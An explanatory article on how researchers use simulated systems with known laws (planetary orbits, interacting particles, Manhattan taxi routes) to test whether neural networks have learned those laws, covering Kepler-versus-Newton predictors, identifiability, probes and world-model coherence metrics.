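# Simulated physical systems with known laws as tests of what a neural network has learned

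## Why researchers test networks on systems whose laws are known

A neural network is a program whose behavior depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. During training, the program processes examples while a procedure measures the error in its outputs and makes small changes to the weights to reduce it. The result often predicts very well without providing a useful explanation, because nobody can see a rule by looking at a hundred million weights.

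One way to study this gap is to train networks on systems whose laws are already known. For example, a researcher can simulate planets moving under gravity, train a network on the simulated paths, and check whether the network has recovered the law of gravity or only predicts the paths well. The answer depends a good deal on what "recovered" means, and researchers have used the word for different findings.

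### Microscope AI and the need for an answer key

Part of the motivation comes from microscope AI, a proposal for how people might use advanced AI. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher posting as evhub (2019), described it in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*. At the time, Olah led a team at OpenAI that worked on interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained networks. Hubinger stressed that the post gave his own reading of Olah's views. The proposal starts from the premise that AI agents, systems that take actions in the world, are dangerous and that nobody has to build them. People could instead train a model to predict a large body of data, inspect its insides to find out what it has learned, and act on those findings themselves.

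Olah used Google Translate as a contrast. People normally use it for its translations. A microscope version would be an interface to all the linguistic knowledge implicit in the system, and would be valuable for that even if it never translated a sentence for anyone. By Hubinger's account, Olah mostly agreed that microscopes would struggle to compete with agents, and he had more hope for other uses of interpretability, such as auditing a model before its release.

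Scientists have tried on a small scale to extract new knowledge from trained networks. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a survey of attempts to work out networks' computations in detail, describes several cases. In one, researchers extracted new chess concepts from the chess program AlphaZero and taught them to top grandmasters. In another, they analyzed an image network and found previously unknown features of cell shape that predict which proteins an immune cell produces. Similarly, AMIR Lab's *AI as Biology's Digital Microscope* traces circuits inside protein models to locate the parts of a protein that matter for its function.

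An interpretation of a neural network can be convincing and wrong. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* describes interpretations that looked persuasive but later turned out to be false, and rival methods that gave different explanations of the same behavior. Some methods for marking which parts of an input mattered produced marks that did not depend on the model at all. According to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a key challenge is to distinguish explanations that reflect a model's computation from stories that people have imposed on it.

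Microscope AI is meant for domains where nobody knows the law yet. Suppose someone trains a network on data from such a domain, inspects it and announces a formula. The network may have learned a regularity that fits the data but isn't the law. Or the network may have learned the law, and the inspection method may have attributed to it a formula that it doesn't compute. In either case the formula can look plausible, and there is no known law to check it against.

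A simulator gives researchers an answer key they would otherwise lack. Because they wrote the law into the simulator, they know the exact formula and the exact value of every hidden quantity at every moment. They withhold these from the network during training and use them afterwards to check what it has learned.

Knowing the law that generated the data does not tell researchers what the network computes. The same survey describes a stricter kind of test, in which interpretability researchers compile a small program into a network's weights so that they know what the network itself computes. They have no such knowledge of a network trained on simulated orbits. If an interpretation of that network doesn't match Newton's law, the network may not have learned the law, or the interpretation may be wrong. Much of the dispute over these experiments is about which explanation is correct.

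### Orbits, particles and city routes

Researchers in this area repeatedly use three kinds of system, which differ in how much correct information about the system they give the network at the start.

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) is the main study that uses planetary orbits. Its network receives the x and y coordinates of a sun and its planets, recorded at regular intervals, and predicts the next ones. The hidden truth consists of the bodies' masses, relative positions and relative velocities, together with Newton's force law. The simulation leaves out the planets' pull on one another, which is tiny compared with the sun's.

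Interacting particles make an easier starting point, because the network gets the full state. In *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020) simulated groups of four or eight particles in two and three dimensions. The network receives each particle's current motion and its properties, including mass and electric charge, and predicts its acceleration at that instant. The network is not given the force law. The simulations used six different laws, including gravity-like attraction, forces between electric charges, springs, and an artificial force that vanishes when two particles come closer than a set distance.

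City routes pose the same problem in an easily pictured form, though they involve no physics. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) took the start and end points of real taxi rides in Manhattan and generated routes between them. Their network receives the origin, the destination and the turns so far ("east", "north" and so on), but never a map, and predicts the next turn. The structure hidden from the network is the street graph, with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. The state at any moment is the current intersection plus the destination, and the rules for moving from one state to the next correspond to the force law for planets.

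### The laws of Kepler and Newton

Orbits have a special place among these systems because history supplies two famous answers to the same prediction problem. Johannes Kepler published three laws of planetary motion in the early seventeenth century. His first law is that each planet moves on an ellipse, a stretched circle, with the sun at one of the ellipse's two focal points:

$$r = \frac{L(1-e^2)}{1+e\cos\theta}$$

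Here $r$ is the planet's distance from the sun, and $\theta$ is the angle at the sun between the planet and the point of its orbit nearest the sun. $L$ is half the longest diameter of the ellipse. The eccentricity $e$ measures how stretched the orbit is, with 0 for a circle and values near 1 for a long, thin orbit.

The second law is that a line from the sun to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times, so that the planet moves faster when it is closer in:

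$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \frac{1}{2}r^2\frac{d\theta}{dt} = \text{constant}$$

with $A$ the area swept and $t$ the time. The third law links the size of an orbit to the time $T$ that one full circuit takes:

$$T^2 = kL^3$$

where $k$ is the same number for every planet of a given sun.

None of this mentions mass or force. Isaac Newton brought those in later the same century. His second law of motion relates the total force $\mathbf{F}$ on a body to its mass $m$ and its acceleration $\mathbf{a}$, the rate at which its velocity changes, and his law of gravitation gives the force that one body exerts on another:

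$$\mathbf{F} = m\mathbf{a} \qquad\qquad \mathbf{F} = G\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}\hat{\mathbf{r}}$$

In the second formula, $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two masses, $r$ is the distance between them, $G$ is the gravitational constant, and $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ is an arrow of length one that points from the body the force acts on toward the other body.

Kepler's laws follow from Newton's, and for a circular orbit the third law takes only a couple of lines. Let the sun have mass $M$ and the planet mass $m$, with $M$ much the larger. Setting $ma = GMm/r^2$ gives the planet an acceleration of $GM/r^2$. A planet on a circle of radius $L$ covers a distance $2\pi L$ in time $T$, and geometry requires an acceleration of $4\pi^2L/T^2$ toward the center. Equate the two, with $r = L$, and

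$$T^2 = \frac{4\pi^2}{GM}L^3$$

So Kepler's unexplained constant $k$ has the mass of the sun inside it.

The planet's own mass $m$ canceled, so the path of a light planet around a heavy sun contains almost no information about $m$, even though $m$ appears in the formula for the force. Researchers say that $m$ is not identifiable from the path, meaning that no learner could recover it from that data.

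Kepler's and Newton's laws give practically the same positions for a single planet. In *Accelerating scientific discovery with the common task framework*, Kutz, Battaglia and colleagues (2025) point out that Newton's mechanics brought no great gain in accuracy over Kepler's for some time. Its advantage was that the same equations also work for a trip to the moon. Orbits are an awkward test of what a network has learned because a network that predicts them extremely well might contain something like Newton's laws, something like Kepler's, or a patchwork that resembles neither.

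### The networks and the tools

Most of these networks learn by next-step prediction. They train on sequences of items, called tokens, and at each point the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. The actual next token is the correct answer, so researchers do not have to label the data. If the data are numbers, researchers can divide their range into narrow bins and treat each bin as a token, as Vafa and colleagues did with planetary coordinates. After training, researchers can generate a whole orbit or route by repeatedly adding the network's prediction to the input and running the network again.

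The transformer is the network design behind today's language models, and both the orbit study and the taxi study used it. It turns each token into a vector, or list of numbers, which a stack of layers then revises. In each layer, a step called attention calculates how much weight to give each earlier token and mixes information from those tokens into the current vector. A second step transforms each vector separately. The model uses the final vector to compute the probabilities for the next token. Nothing in this design is specific to bodies, distances or forces, so any physics a transformer learns must come from the data.

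Activations are the numbers a network computes as it turns an input into an output. Unlike weights, which stay fixed after training, they change with each input. The smaller transformer in the taxi study has 12 layers and represents each token as a vector of 768 activations. If a network tracks a hidden quantity, such as a planet's velocity or a taxi's current intersection, researchers can look for it in the activations.

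Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained network on a new and usually small dataset. The weights start from their trained values, so what the network learned earlier affects how it fits the new examples and especially how it handles cases they don't cover. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned their orbit network to output the force on a planet instead of its next position. They reasoned that a network that already relied on Newton's mechanics should need only a few examples to predict the remaining forces correctly.

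A linear probe tests whether some quantity is present in a network's activations. The researcher freezes the network, runs it on many inputs, and records the activation vector $\mathbf{h}$ for each one along with the true value $y$ of a quantity such as the planet's speed. They then fit weights $\mathbf{w}$ and an offset $b$ so that $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h}+b$ is as close to $y$ as possible. If the fit also works on new inputs, the quantity is decodable. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* cautions that this establishes a correlation, and the network may not use the quantity. A probe also detects only quantities the researcher has chosen to test for.

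Graph networks have more structure built in. Cranmer and colleagues treat each particle as a node in a graph. For every pair of interacting particles, a small network $\phi^e$ computes a vector, the message. The graph network adds up the messages arriving at each particle, and a second small network $\phi^v$ turns the sum into a prediction:

$$\hat{\mathbf{a}}_i = \phi^v\Big(\mathbf{v}_i,\ \sum_{j\neq i}\phi^e(\mathbf{v}_i,\mathbf{v}_j)\Big)$$

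where $\mathbf{v}_i$ and $\mathbf{v}_j$ list the properties of particles $i$ and $j$, and $\hat{\mathbf{a}}_i$ is the predicted acceleration of particle $i$. The resemblance to Newton's scheme is plain: a force for each pair, a sum of forces, then division by mass. But it is only a resemblance, because both small networks can learn any function that fits, and nothing obliges a message to be a force.

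Symbolic regression is a search for a short formula that fits given inputs and outputs. The program that Cranmer and colleagues used builds candidates from variables, constants and operations such as addition, division and exponentials. It scores each candidate on accuracy and simplicity, recombines the better ones, and repeats. The computation required grows exponentially with the number of variables and operations, so the method suits small problems. Symbolic regression on the inputs and outputs of a trained network, or of one part of it such as $\phi^e$, is called symbolic distillation.

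### What a simulated test leaves out

Researchers can simulate as much clean data as their computing budget allows. The orbit network trained on ten million sequences, each from a different solar system, whereas Kepler worked from Tycho Brahe's observations of one. Real instruments also add noise. Kutz and colleagues, who propose a shared set of benchmark problems for scientific machine learning, argue that methods that need numerically accurate data are rarely suitable for discovery from real measurements, so their benchmark scores performance on noisy data and on scarce data separately.

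When a system's laws are known, the experimenter can supply the right variables. When Cranmer and colleagues searched for force laws, they supplied masses, charges and positions, and added the displacement and distance between particles to help the search. Someone facing an unknown law has to work out which variables matter, which can take most of the effort. Astronomers predicted the positions of the planets for well over a thousand years using earth-centered systems of circles upon circles, and Kepler's ellipses became possible only after Copernicus moved the origin of the coordinates to the sun.

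An experimenter who expects a particular law can choose a network that suits it and recognize the law when it appears in an unfamiliar algebraic form. Cranmer and colleagues also tried their method on simulated dark matter, where no exact formula was available. There they had to judge the result by its fit to the data and by whether it made physical sense, which are weaker checks than comparison with a known formula.

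These conditions make the simulated test easy, so passing it is only weak evidence that a method would work in a laboratory. A method that fails the test when the data determine the law is unlikely to find a law in a laboratory either.

Researchers who report that a network "recovered the law" may mean any of the following, and a network can meet one of these standards and fail another:

1. Its predictions are accurate on new sequences of the kind it trained on.
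2. Its outputs fit together into one coherent map, so that, for example, two routes to the same intersection with the same destination allow the same onward turns.
3. After fine-tuning on a few examples of a new task, it generalizes to other cases as the law would.
4. A probe can read the physical quantities in the law from its activations.
5. It uses those quantities, so that altering one inside the network changes the output in the way the law predicts.
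6. Symbolic regression on the network, or on a part of it, returns the correct formula.
7. It keeps working outside the range of conditions that its training covered.

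## Accurate prediction and knowledge of a law

The easiest way to test a network trained on orbits is to see how well it predicts. Anyone who takes a good score as proof that the network has learned the law of gravity relies on an argument like this one:

1. The network accurately predicts orbits that were not in its training data.
2. The law of gravity generated those orbits.
3. Only a procedure that contains the law could predict them so accurately.
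4. Therefore the network has learned the law.

Researchers can check the first premise by measurement, and the transformer that Vafa and colleagues trained satisfies it almost perfectly. The model can't have memorized the test orbits, because they come from solar systems outside the training set. The second premise is true because the researchers wrote the simulator. The third premise is false, since Kepler predicted the planets' motions very well without a law of force.

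A more modest version of the argument is that the law is the most compact account of the data, so a network with enough data will probably learn it. Vafa and colleagues describe a similar hope behind large predictive models. They compare it to the path from Kepler to Newton, and to animal breeders, who noticed patterns in the traits of offspring long before Mendel had a theory of genetics. This version of the argument may be right for some networks, but it's a claim about which procedures training tends to produce. A prediction score can't settle it, because very different procedures can get the same score, which statisticians call the Rashomon effect.

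### Two predictors for one orbit

Suppose a planet orbits a sun fixed at the origin. An observer records the planet's position $\mathbf{r}$ at intervals of length $d$ and wants to know the next position.

A Newtonian predictor computes the acceleration from the current state and steps the motion forward. For a short interval $d$, the positions just after and just before time $t$ are

$$\mathbf{r}(t\pm d) = \mathbf{r}(t) \pm d\,\mathbf{v}(t) + \frac{d^2}{2}\mathbf{a}(t) \pm \dots$$

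with $\mathbf{v}$ the velocity and $\mathbf{a}$ the acceleration. Add the two versions and the velocity cancels, as does the next term in the series. Newton's laws give the acceleration as $-GM\mathbf{r}/|\mathbf{r}|^3$, so

$$\mathbf{r}(t+d) \approx 2\mathbf{r}(t) - \mathbf{r}(t-d) - GM\,d^2\,\frac{\mathbf{r}(t)}{|\mathbf{r}(t)|^3}$$

The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the last one bends it toward the sun. The formula uses two past positions because the law gives only the acceleration, and the planet's velocity must be calculated from the difference between them.

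One example is a circular orbit of radius 1, with $GM = 1$ and a time step of $d = 0.2$. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) used these values of $GM$ and $d$ for its simulated orbits. If the last two positions are $(0.98007, -0.19867)$ and $(1, 0)$, the straight-line part gives $(1.01993, 0.19867)$. The last term subtracts $0.04$ from the first coordinate, so the prediction is $(0.97993, 0.19867)$. The true position is $(0.98007, 0.19867)$, so the error is about $0.00013$. On this orbit the error is close to $d^4/12$, so halving the time step cuts it by a factor of about sixteen.

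A Keplerian predictor fits an ellipse to the past positions and continues along it. Start from Kepler's first law, $r = L(1-e^2)/(1+e\cos\theta)$, and multiply out the denominator. Let $\mathbf{e}$ be an arrow of length $e$ that points from the sun to the place where the planet comes closest. Then $e\,r\cos\theta$ is just $\mathbf{e}\cdot\mathbf{r}$, and with $p$ as shorthand for $L(1-e^2)$ the law becomes

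$$|\mathbf{r}| + \mathbf{e}\cdot\mathbf{r} = p$$

The observer knows $\mathbf{r}$. The unknowns are $p$ and the two components of $\mathbf{e}$, and the equation is linear in all three, so three positions are enough to fix the ellipse.

Kepler's second law then fixes the pace. The predictor calculates the area that the line from the sun swept between the last two observations. It moves the planet along the ellipse until the line has swept the same area again. (This assumes that the planet doesn't complete a whole circuit between observations.)

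For the circular orbit, the calculation also uses the earlier position $(0.92106, -0.38942)$. All three positions lie at distance 1, so the only solution is $\mathbf{e} = 0$ and $p = 1$, a circle of radius 1. The planet swept an area of $0.1$ in the last interval. Sweeping the same area again moves it through an angle of $0.2$, to $(0.98007, 0.19867)$, which is exactly right. The calculation doesn't use mass, force or a value for $GM$.

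The two predictions differ by about $0.00013$. Vafa and colleagues divided each coordinate's range of 100 astronomical units (one unit is the distance from the earth to the sun) into 7,000 bins, so each bin is about $0.014$ units wide. If the orbit in the example were the size of the earth's, the gap would be about a hundredth of a bin, and both predictors would nearly always output the same token.

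The Newtonian predictor used two positions and the other used three, but the Newtonian one also used the value of $GM$. In the orbits of Liu and colleagues, $GM$ is always 1, so two positions are enough for a short time step. Vafa and colleagues gave their stars masses between 0.5 and 5, so a Newtonian predictor would first have to estimate $GM$ from how sharply the path bends, which takes a third position. The three positions above give an estimate of $0.9967$.

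That estimate is sensitive to noise. An error of $0.001$ in the middle position can shift it by about 5%, because the calculation doubles the error and then divides by $d^2 = 0.04$. A Keplerian predictor can fit its ellipse to a hundred positions and average out most of the noise. Liu and colleagues trained transformers that encode the quantities of one predictor or the other. They attribute the Keplerian transformers' smaller errors in long forecasts to this difference, so choosing a network by its accuracy would have selected one that fits ellipses.

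Long forecasts are still a stricter test than single steps. In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict a pendulum's next state from two images, then ran each network on its own predictions for 400 steps. A network that repeatedly predicted visual features had a typical angle error of 0.88 radians, or about 50 degrees. A second network, which read the starting state from the same images and advanced it with learned equations of motion, had an error of 0.22 radians. Long forecasts can expose a network whose errors build up, but they can't distinguish the two orbit predictors, because an exact Keplerian predictor stays on the right ellipse forever.

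### What trajectories can determine

A learner that looks for a force may still find the wrong one if the data are too uniform. On a circular orbit of radius 1, gravity with $GM = 1$ pulls the planet inward with an acceleration of 1. A spring attached to the sun, with a pull proportional to distance, can produce the same acceleration. The Newtonian step with this spring's force gives the same $(0.97993, 0.19867)$. At distance 2 the spring would pull eight times as hard as gravity, but a planet on this circle never reaches that distance. Elongated orbits distinguish the two forces, because the sun is at the center of the ellipse under the spring's force and at one focus under gravity.

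Other ambiguities remain no matter how many orbits of light planets the learner has. The force on a planet, $GMm/r^2$, depends on the planet's mass $m$, which the path doesn't reveal, so nobody can work out the force from the path alone. $G$ and $M$ affect the path only as a product, so doubling $G$ and halving $M$ leaves every position unchanged. A learner can recover $GM$ from the path, but it can't separate $G$ from $M$ unless it gets one of them from another source.

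Shetty and Braga-Neto (2026), in *LLM-IDEA*, use a standard test for problems of this kind. It asks how much each predicted observation would change if one changed each parameter slightly, and arranges the answers in a matrix:

$$S_{ij} = \frac{\partial f_i}{\partial \theta_j}$$

where $f_i$ is the $i$-th predicted observation and $\theta_j$ the $j$-th parameter. If the columns are independent, the data determine the parameters, at least near the values tested. If they aren't, then outside some exceptional cases there is a way to change the parameters together without changing any prediction. For a light planet with parameters $G$, $M$ and $m$, the column for $m$ contains only zeros and the other two are proportional to each other. That leaves one independent column for three parameters, and the data determine one number, $GM$. The matrix can also have independent columns that are so nearly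 dependent that small errors in the data swamp the answer. Shetty and Braga-Neto call the parameters practically non-identifiable in that case.

They built this test into an AI agent that designs experiments, so that when the agent stops making progress, it can tell whether to search harder, run a better experiment of the same kind, or change the kind of experiment. They also applied the test to 62 systems from a public benchmark, each with unknown constants. The first round of data determined the constants in 60 of them. Another system needed one extra starting condition. For the last, an electrical circuit, no experiment that the rules allowed could have helped.

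Researchers can easily set an unfair test without noticing. Shetty and Braga-Neto found two simulated worlds in another benchmark, DiscoverPhysics, where the top grade for explanation required a distinction that no permitted experiment could make. All 15 models that predicted the trajectories accurately in those worlds failed on explanation, compared with 5 of 9 accurate models in worlds without this defect. This is evidence, though from small samples, that some of the apparent gap between prediction and understanding came from the grading.

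The same question arises for the orbit transformer. Vafa and colleagues drew each planet's mass independently from a range spanning a factor of ten thousand and left out the planets' pull on one another, which might have given some clue to their masses. Two planets could therefore follow nearly identical paths while the forces on them differed by a factor of thousands. Calculating those forces with Newton's law requires the masses, so a network's failure to output the forces from positions alone doesn't show that it lacks the law.

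Vafa and colleagues accounted for the masses in their force tests. In the test where the network had to draw force arrows, they rescaled the arrows so that the longest in each sequence had length 1. This removes the effect of the masses, so the arrows depend only on the planet's position relative to the sun. In the test on the size of the force, they kept the masses in but supplied the true force at two moments of each test orbit. With the right law, one such value is enough to calculate the force along the rest of that orbit, because only the distance changes.

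They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, which removes much of the ambiguity. Both bodies then visibly orbit their common center of mass, and the ratio of their distances from it gives the ratio of their masses. Kepler's third law, with the sum of the two masses in place of $M$, gives $G$ times the total mass. Since $G$ is the same in every system, only one overall scale remains undetermined, and a few force values can supply it.

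So a fair test asks only for identifiable quantities, or hands over whatever the data leave out.

### How small errors shift a physical quantity

The first premise, that the network predicts accurately, depends on how accuracy is measured, since a network can be accurate by one measure and clearly wrong by another. Nishi, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Misgeneralization in Physical Sequence Modeling*, studied networks that generate new trajectories instead of continuing a given one. Each trajectory looked plausible, but the networks produced too many with some energies or path lengths and too few with others.

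Most of their networks were diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from data and then generate a new trajectory by starting from pure noise and cleaning it up in steps. The researchers picked a physical quantity, generated training trajectories so that its values were evenly spread over a range, and trained the network on the trajectories alone. Then they measured the quantity in the network's own trajectories. They used five tasks:

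- a sine wave, where the quantity is the period, between 32 and 128 time steps
- the tent map, a simple rule $x_{t+1} = s\min(x_t, 1-x_t)$, where the quantity is $s$, between 0 and 2
- the logistic map, $x_{t+1} = s\,x_t(1-x_t)$, a model of population growth, with $s$ between 0 and 4
- a double pendulum, where the quantity is the energy
- routes through a maze, where the quantity is the length of the path

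The error measure is total variation, the share of trajectories that would have to move to a different value for the distribution to match the intended one. It runs from 0 to 1. The ranges below cover three training runs. The last column concerns the researchers' forecast of the network's behavior.

| Task | Training data vs. intended | Network vs. intended | Forecast vs. network |
|---|---|---|---|
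| Sine wave | 0.003–0.004 | 0.026–0.044 | 0.027–0.044 |
| Tent map | 0.003–0.004 | 0.186–0.204 | 0.036–0.084 |
| Logistic map | 0.003–0.004 | 0.097–0.155 | 0.032–0.108 |
| Double pendulum | 0.040 | 0.136–0.164 | 0.046–0.057 |
| Maze | 0.039–0.041 | 0.361–0.431 | 0.113–0.179 |

The pendulum network produced too much energy, and the maze network's paths were too long. On the tent map, values of $s$ between about 1.1 and 1.4 came up too often, and values above 1.5 too rarely.

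Nishi and colleagues' explanation is that small errors don't cancel when they pass through the measurement. Suppose half of the trajectories should have a low value of some quantity and half a high value. If small errors turn 10% of the low trajectories into high ones, but only 4% of the high into low, the network ends up with 53% high. For the pendulum, the researchers calculate velocity from the difference between positions 0.02 time units apart, so an error of 0.001 in one position changes the velocity by 0.05. Energy depends on the square of velocity, so random jitter in a slow, smooth swing tends to add energy. Similarly, small detours tend to lengthen a path.

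To forecast the shift, they built what they call a data deviation kernel, a recipe for imitating the network's errors. It takes a training trajectory and swaps short pieces of it for similar pieces from other training trajectories, with closer matches more likely. It adds random noise where the swaps supply too little variation. The researchers then measure the quantity in the altered trajectory. Repeating this many times gives $K(s'\mid s)$, the probability that a trajectory generated with value $s$ comes out with value $s'$. If $\pi(s)$ is the intended distribution, the forecast is

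$$\pi_{\text{dev}}(s') = \int K(s'\mid s)\,\pi(s)\,ds$$

The main comparisons used alterations matched in size to the trained network's errors, but did not use the direction of those errors.

The forecasts were good for the tent map and the pendulum. For the sine wave there was hardly any shift to forecast. The logistic map result is less convincing than the paper's summary suggests, because in two of the three runs the forecast was 70% and 77% as far from the network's distribution as the intended distribution was. The recipe also applies only to diffusion models. A transformer trained on the tent map had an even larger shift, 0.368, but Nishi and colleagues don't yet have a kernel for transformers.

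None of the simpler explanations tested on the tent map accounted for the whole shift. Tripling the length of training changed it from 0.186 to 0.178, and a wider network had a shift of 0.190. Restricting $s$ to values below 0.5 reduced it to 0.078, which fits the idea that the size of the shift depends on how trajectories are arranged around the quantity.

Energy drift doesn't show that these networks failed to learn the rules, because a program that contains the exact law but makes small random errors would also drift. A network can also have the right distribution without having learned the law. The most effective fix in the study gave the network a new coordinate system in which errors in opposite directions roughly balance. This cut the shift to between 0.020 and 0.043 in all five tasks. To get an actual trajectory from this system, the researchers take the network's output and look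 up one of the stored trajectories close to it. The energies then have the right proportions because the stored pendulum paths already have the right energies.

### When prediction is enough

An essay in The Transmitter, a neuroscience publication, cites the orbit transformer as a reason not to settle too quickly for prediction without understanding. The essay grants that most people will probably accept such predictions if they are useful. American science agencies receive about 250 times as much as the national fund for the arts, and the essay argues that the public doesn't pay this much so that scientists can enjoy understanding things. On this view, people want prediction from a model, and whether it contains a law interests mainly philosophers.

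Accurate prediction is enough for many uses, even without knowledge of the law. For a table of where the planets will be next year, an ellipse is as good as a force law, and it may be better if the observations are noisy. A network that replaces a slow simulator also doesn't need to have learned the law, as long as the questions and conditions stay like those in training. Even then, the user has to check the quantity that matters. For example, a robot's routes through a maze may all reach the goal but use more power than planned because they are too long.

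A Keplerian predictor fails on new questions, such as those about force or acceleration, because it has no output for either. In a sense it contains the information, since $GM = h^2/p$, where $h$ is twice the area swept per unit of time. In the worked example, $h = 1$ and $p = 1$, which gives the correct $GM = 1$. But that formula comes from Newton's laws, so the person using it supplies physics that the predictor lacks.

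When conditions change, knowing the law helps only if the predictor also gets the right mass. If the planet's star is twice as heavy, the Keplerian predictor will do fine after three observations, because it takes the shape and pace of the orbit from the data. A Newtonian predictor that still assumes $GM = 1$ will miss by about $0.04$ on the first step.

But suppose a second body, with a tenth of the star's mass, sits at $(2, 0)$. The Newtonian predictor adds one more force of the same form, which moves the predicted first coordinate from $0.97993$ to $0.98393$. The Keplerian predictor cannot make a similar correction, because the planet's path is no longer an ellipse. It can still fit ellipses to the latest few positions, and these may be close for a while, but it cannot calculate the second body's effect before that effect appears in the planet's path.

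## Whether a network's map of a city is coherent

Researchers can't tell from accurate next steps alone what procedure produced them, but they can also compare a network's outputs with each other. A network that works from a map should allow the same onward turns after any two routes that reach the same corner and have the same destination. In the taxi study, Vafa and colleagues measured this in several ways, and networks that almost never predicted an illegal turn scored badly.

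### Three kinds of route

The researchers made three training sets. The "shortest paths" set contains the shortest route between the two ends of each taxi ride. For "noisy shortest paths", they imitated traffic by lengthening the streets at random, did this fifty times, and calculated the shortest routes each time. The "random walks" set doesn't use the taxi data. Each walk starts at a random intersection and takes random legal turns for 3 to 100 steps, and its destination is wherever it ends.

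| Training routes | Sequences | Tokens | Weights in the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 2.9 million | 120 million | 89 million |
| Noisy shortest paths | 31 million | 1.7 billion | 1.5 billion |
| Random walks | 91 million | 4.7 billion | 1.5 billion |

The researchers trained two sizes of transformer on each set and kept the one that predicted unseen routes better. No origin-destination pair appeared in both the training and test data.

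The networks did extremely well by the usual measures. Between 96% and 99% of the routes they generated for new pairs of start and end points were legal all the way to the destination. The shortest-paths network found the true shortest route 97% of the time. Each network's top choice for the next turn was legal nearly 100% of the time.

### How future moves define a state

Vafa and colleagues describe the city as a deterministic finite automaton. It has a finite set of states, a finite set of moves, a starting state, and a rule $\delta(q,a)$ that gives the single state reached by making move $a$ from state $q$. It also has a set of states in which a sequence may end. In the taxi study, this set includes every state except a "reject" state, which every illegal move leads to and no move leaves. Each other state pairs the current intersection with a destination, so 4,580 intersections give about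 21 million states.

The Myhill-Nerode theorem, from the late 1950s, makes it possible to identify such states without seeing the map. Take two histories $s_1$ and $s_2$, meaning two sequences of tokens so far. Call them equivalent if every continuation $x$ is legal after both or illegal after both:

$$s_1 \sim s_2 \iff \text{for every } x:\ \big(s_1x \text{ is legal} \Leftrightarrow s_2x \text{ is legal}\big)$$

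According to the theorem, the smallest automaton that produces these sequences has one state for each group of equivalent histories. So two histories lead to the same state exactly when they allow the same continuations.

The continuations here are whole sequences of moves, and a test that checks only the next move can miss almost everything a model has failed to learn. The paper's example is a version of Connect Four in which players drop disks into seven columns until the board is full. Suppose the columns are 1,000 disks high, and a program picks each column with equal probability without using the state of the board. The program is nearly perfect on a next-move test, because a move is illegal only once its column is full, and so its moves are legal in more than 99% of positions.

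To distinguish two states, a researcher needs a continuation that is legal from one and illegal from the other. The Myhill-Nerode boundary is the set of the shortest such continuations, those that stop at the first move where the two states differ. Write $L^W(q)$ for all the sequences that are legal from state $q$ in the true world $W$. Then

$$\text{MNB}^W(q_1,q_2) = \{a_1\dots a_k \in L^W(q_1)\setminus L^W(q_2)\ :\ a_1\dots a_j \in L^W(q_1)\cap L^W(q_2) \text{ for all } j<k\}$$

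The order matters, because the boundary contains only sequences that are legal from $q_1$ and illegal from $q_2$.

Replacing $L^W$ with $L^m$ in the definition gives the network's boundary, $\text{MNB}^m(s_1,s_2)$, where $L^m(s)$ is the set of sequences that the network $m$ allows after history $s$. Because a network gives every token at least a tiny probability, "allows" needs a cutoff $\epsilon$. In the study, a sequence counted as allowed if each of its tokens got a probability above 0.01. The network recovers the world model, which here means the true street graph and its rules, if $L^m(s)=L^W(q)$ for every state $q$ and every history $s$ that leads to it.

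### Compression and distinction

The metrics compare the two boundaries. Recall is the share of the true boundary that the network also treats as a difference, and precision is the share of the network's boundary that reflects a real difference. Suppose $s_1$ leads to $q_1$ and $s_2$ to $q_2$, and write $B^W$ for the true boundary and $B^m$ for the network's. Let $D^W$ contain every sequence that is legal from $q_1$ but not from $q_2$, and $D^m$ every sequence that the network allows after $s_1$ but not after $s_2$. Then

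$$\text{recall} = \frac{|B^W\cap D^m|}{|B^W|}$$

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|B^m\cap D^W|}{|B^m|}$$

Distinction recall and distinction precision are the averages of these over pairs of different states. Compression precision uses two histories that lead to the same state. The true boundary between them is empty, so the network scores 1 if its own boundary is also empty and 0 otherwise.

For example, a toy map has four intersections: A in the southwest, B in the southeast, C in the northwest and D in the northeast. One-way avenues run north from A to C and from B to D. A two-way street joins C and D, and a one-way diagonal runs southwest from D to A. The map leaves out destinations, so the state is just the current intersection.

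The only legal move from either A or B is north. A taxi that goes north from A reaches C and can only turn east, while a taxi that goes north from B reaches D and can turn west or southwest. So the true boundary of A against B contains one sequence, "north, east", and the true boundary of B against A contains two, "north, west" and "north, southwest".

Suppose the network allows exactly the legal moves in every case but one. If a taxi started at B, drove north and then southwest to A, and from A drove north to C, the network correctly allows it to turn east, but also allows it to turn south, the wrong way down the avenue.

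| Metric | Histories compared | True boundary | Network's boundary | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compression precision | To A from B; to A from C | empty | north, south | 0 |
| Distinction precision | To A from B; starting at B | north, east | north, east; north, south | 1/2 |
| Distinction recall | To A from B; starting at B | north, east | north, east; north, south | 1 |

In the compression row, both taxis are at A after two moves, and the network allows only "north" next for either. A test of single moves would give a score of 1, but the score drops to 0 with two-move continuations, where the error first appears. In the other two rows, the network finds the real difference between A and B, so recall is perfect, but half of the distinctions it makes are false. If the false turn had been west instead of south, "north, west" would no longer separate B from A, and recall for B against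 A would be 1/2.

Nobody can list all the continuations on the real map. To test compression, the researchers sampled 30 complete continuations after one history in a pair and checked whether every token in them also cleared the cutoff after the other history. If any token failed, the pair scored 0. For distinction recall, they calculated the true boundary from all continuations of five moves.

### The scores

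| Training routes | Top next turn is legal | Probe finds the intersection | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

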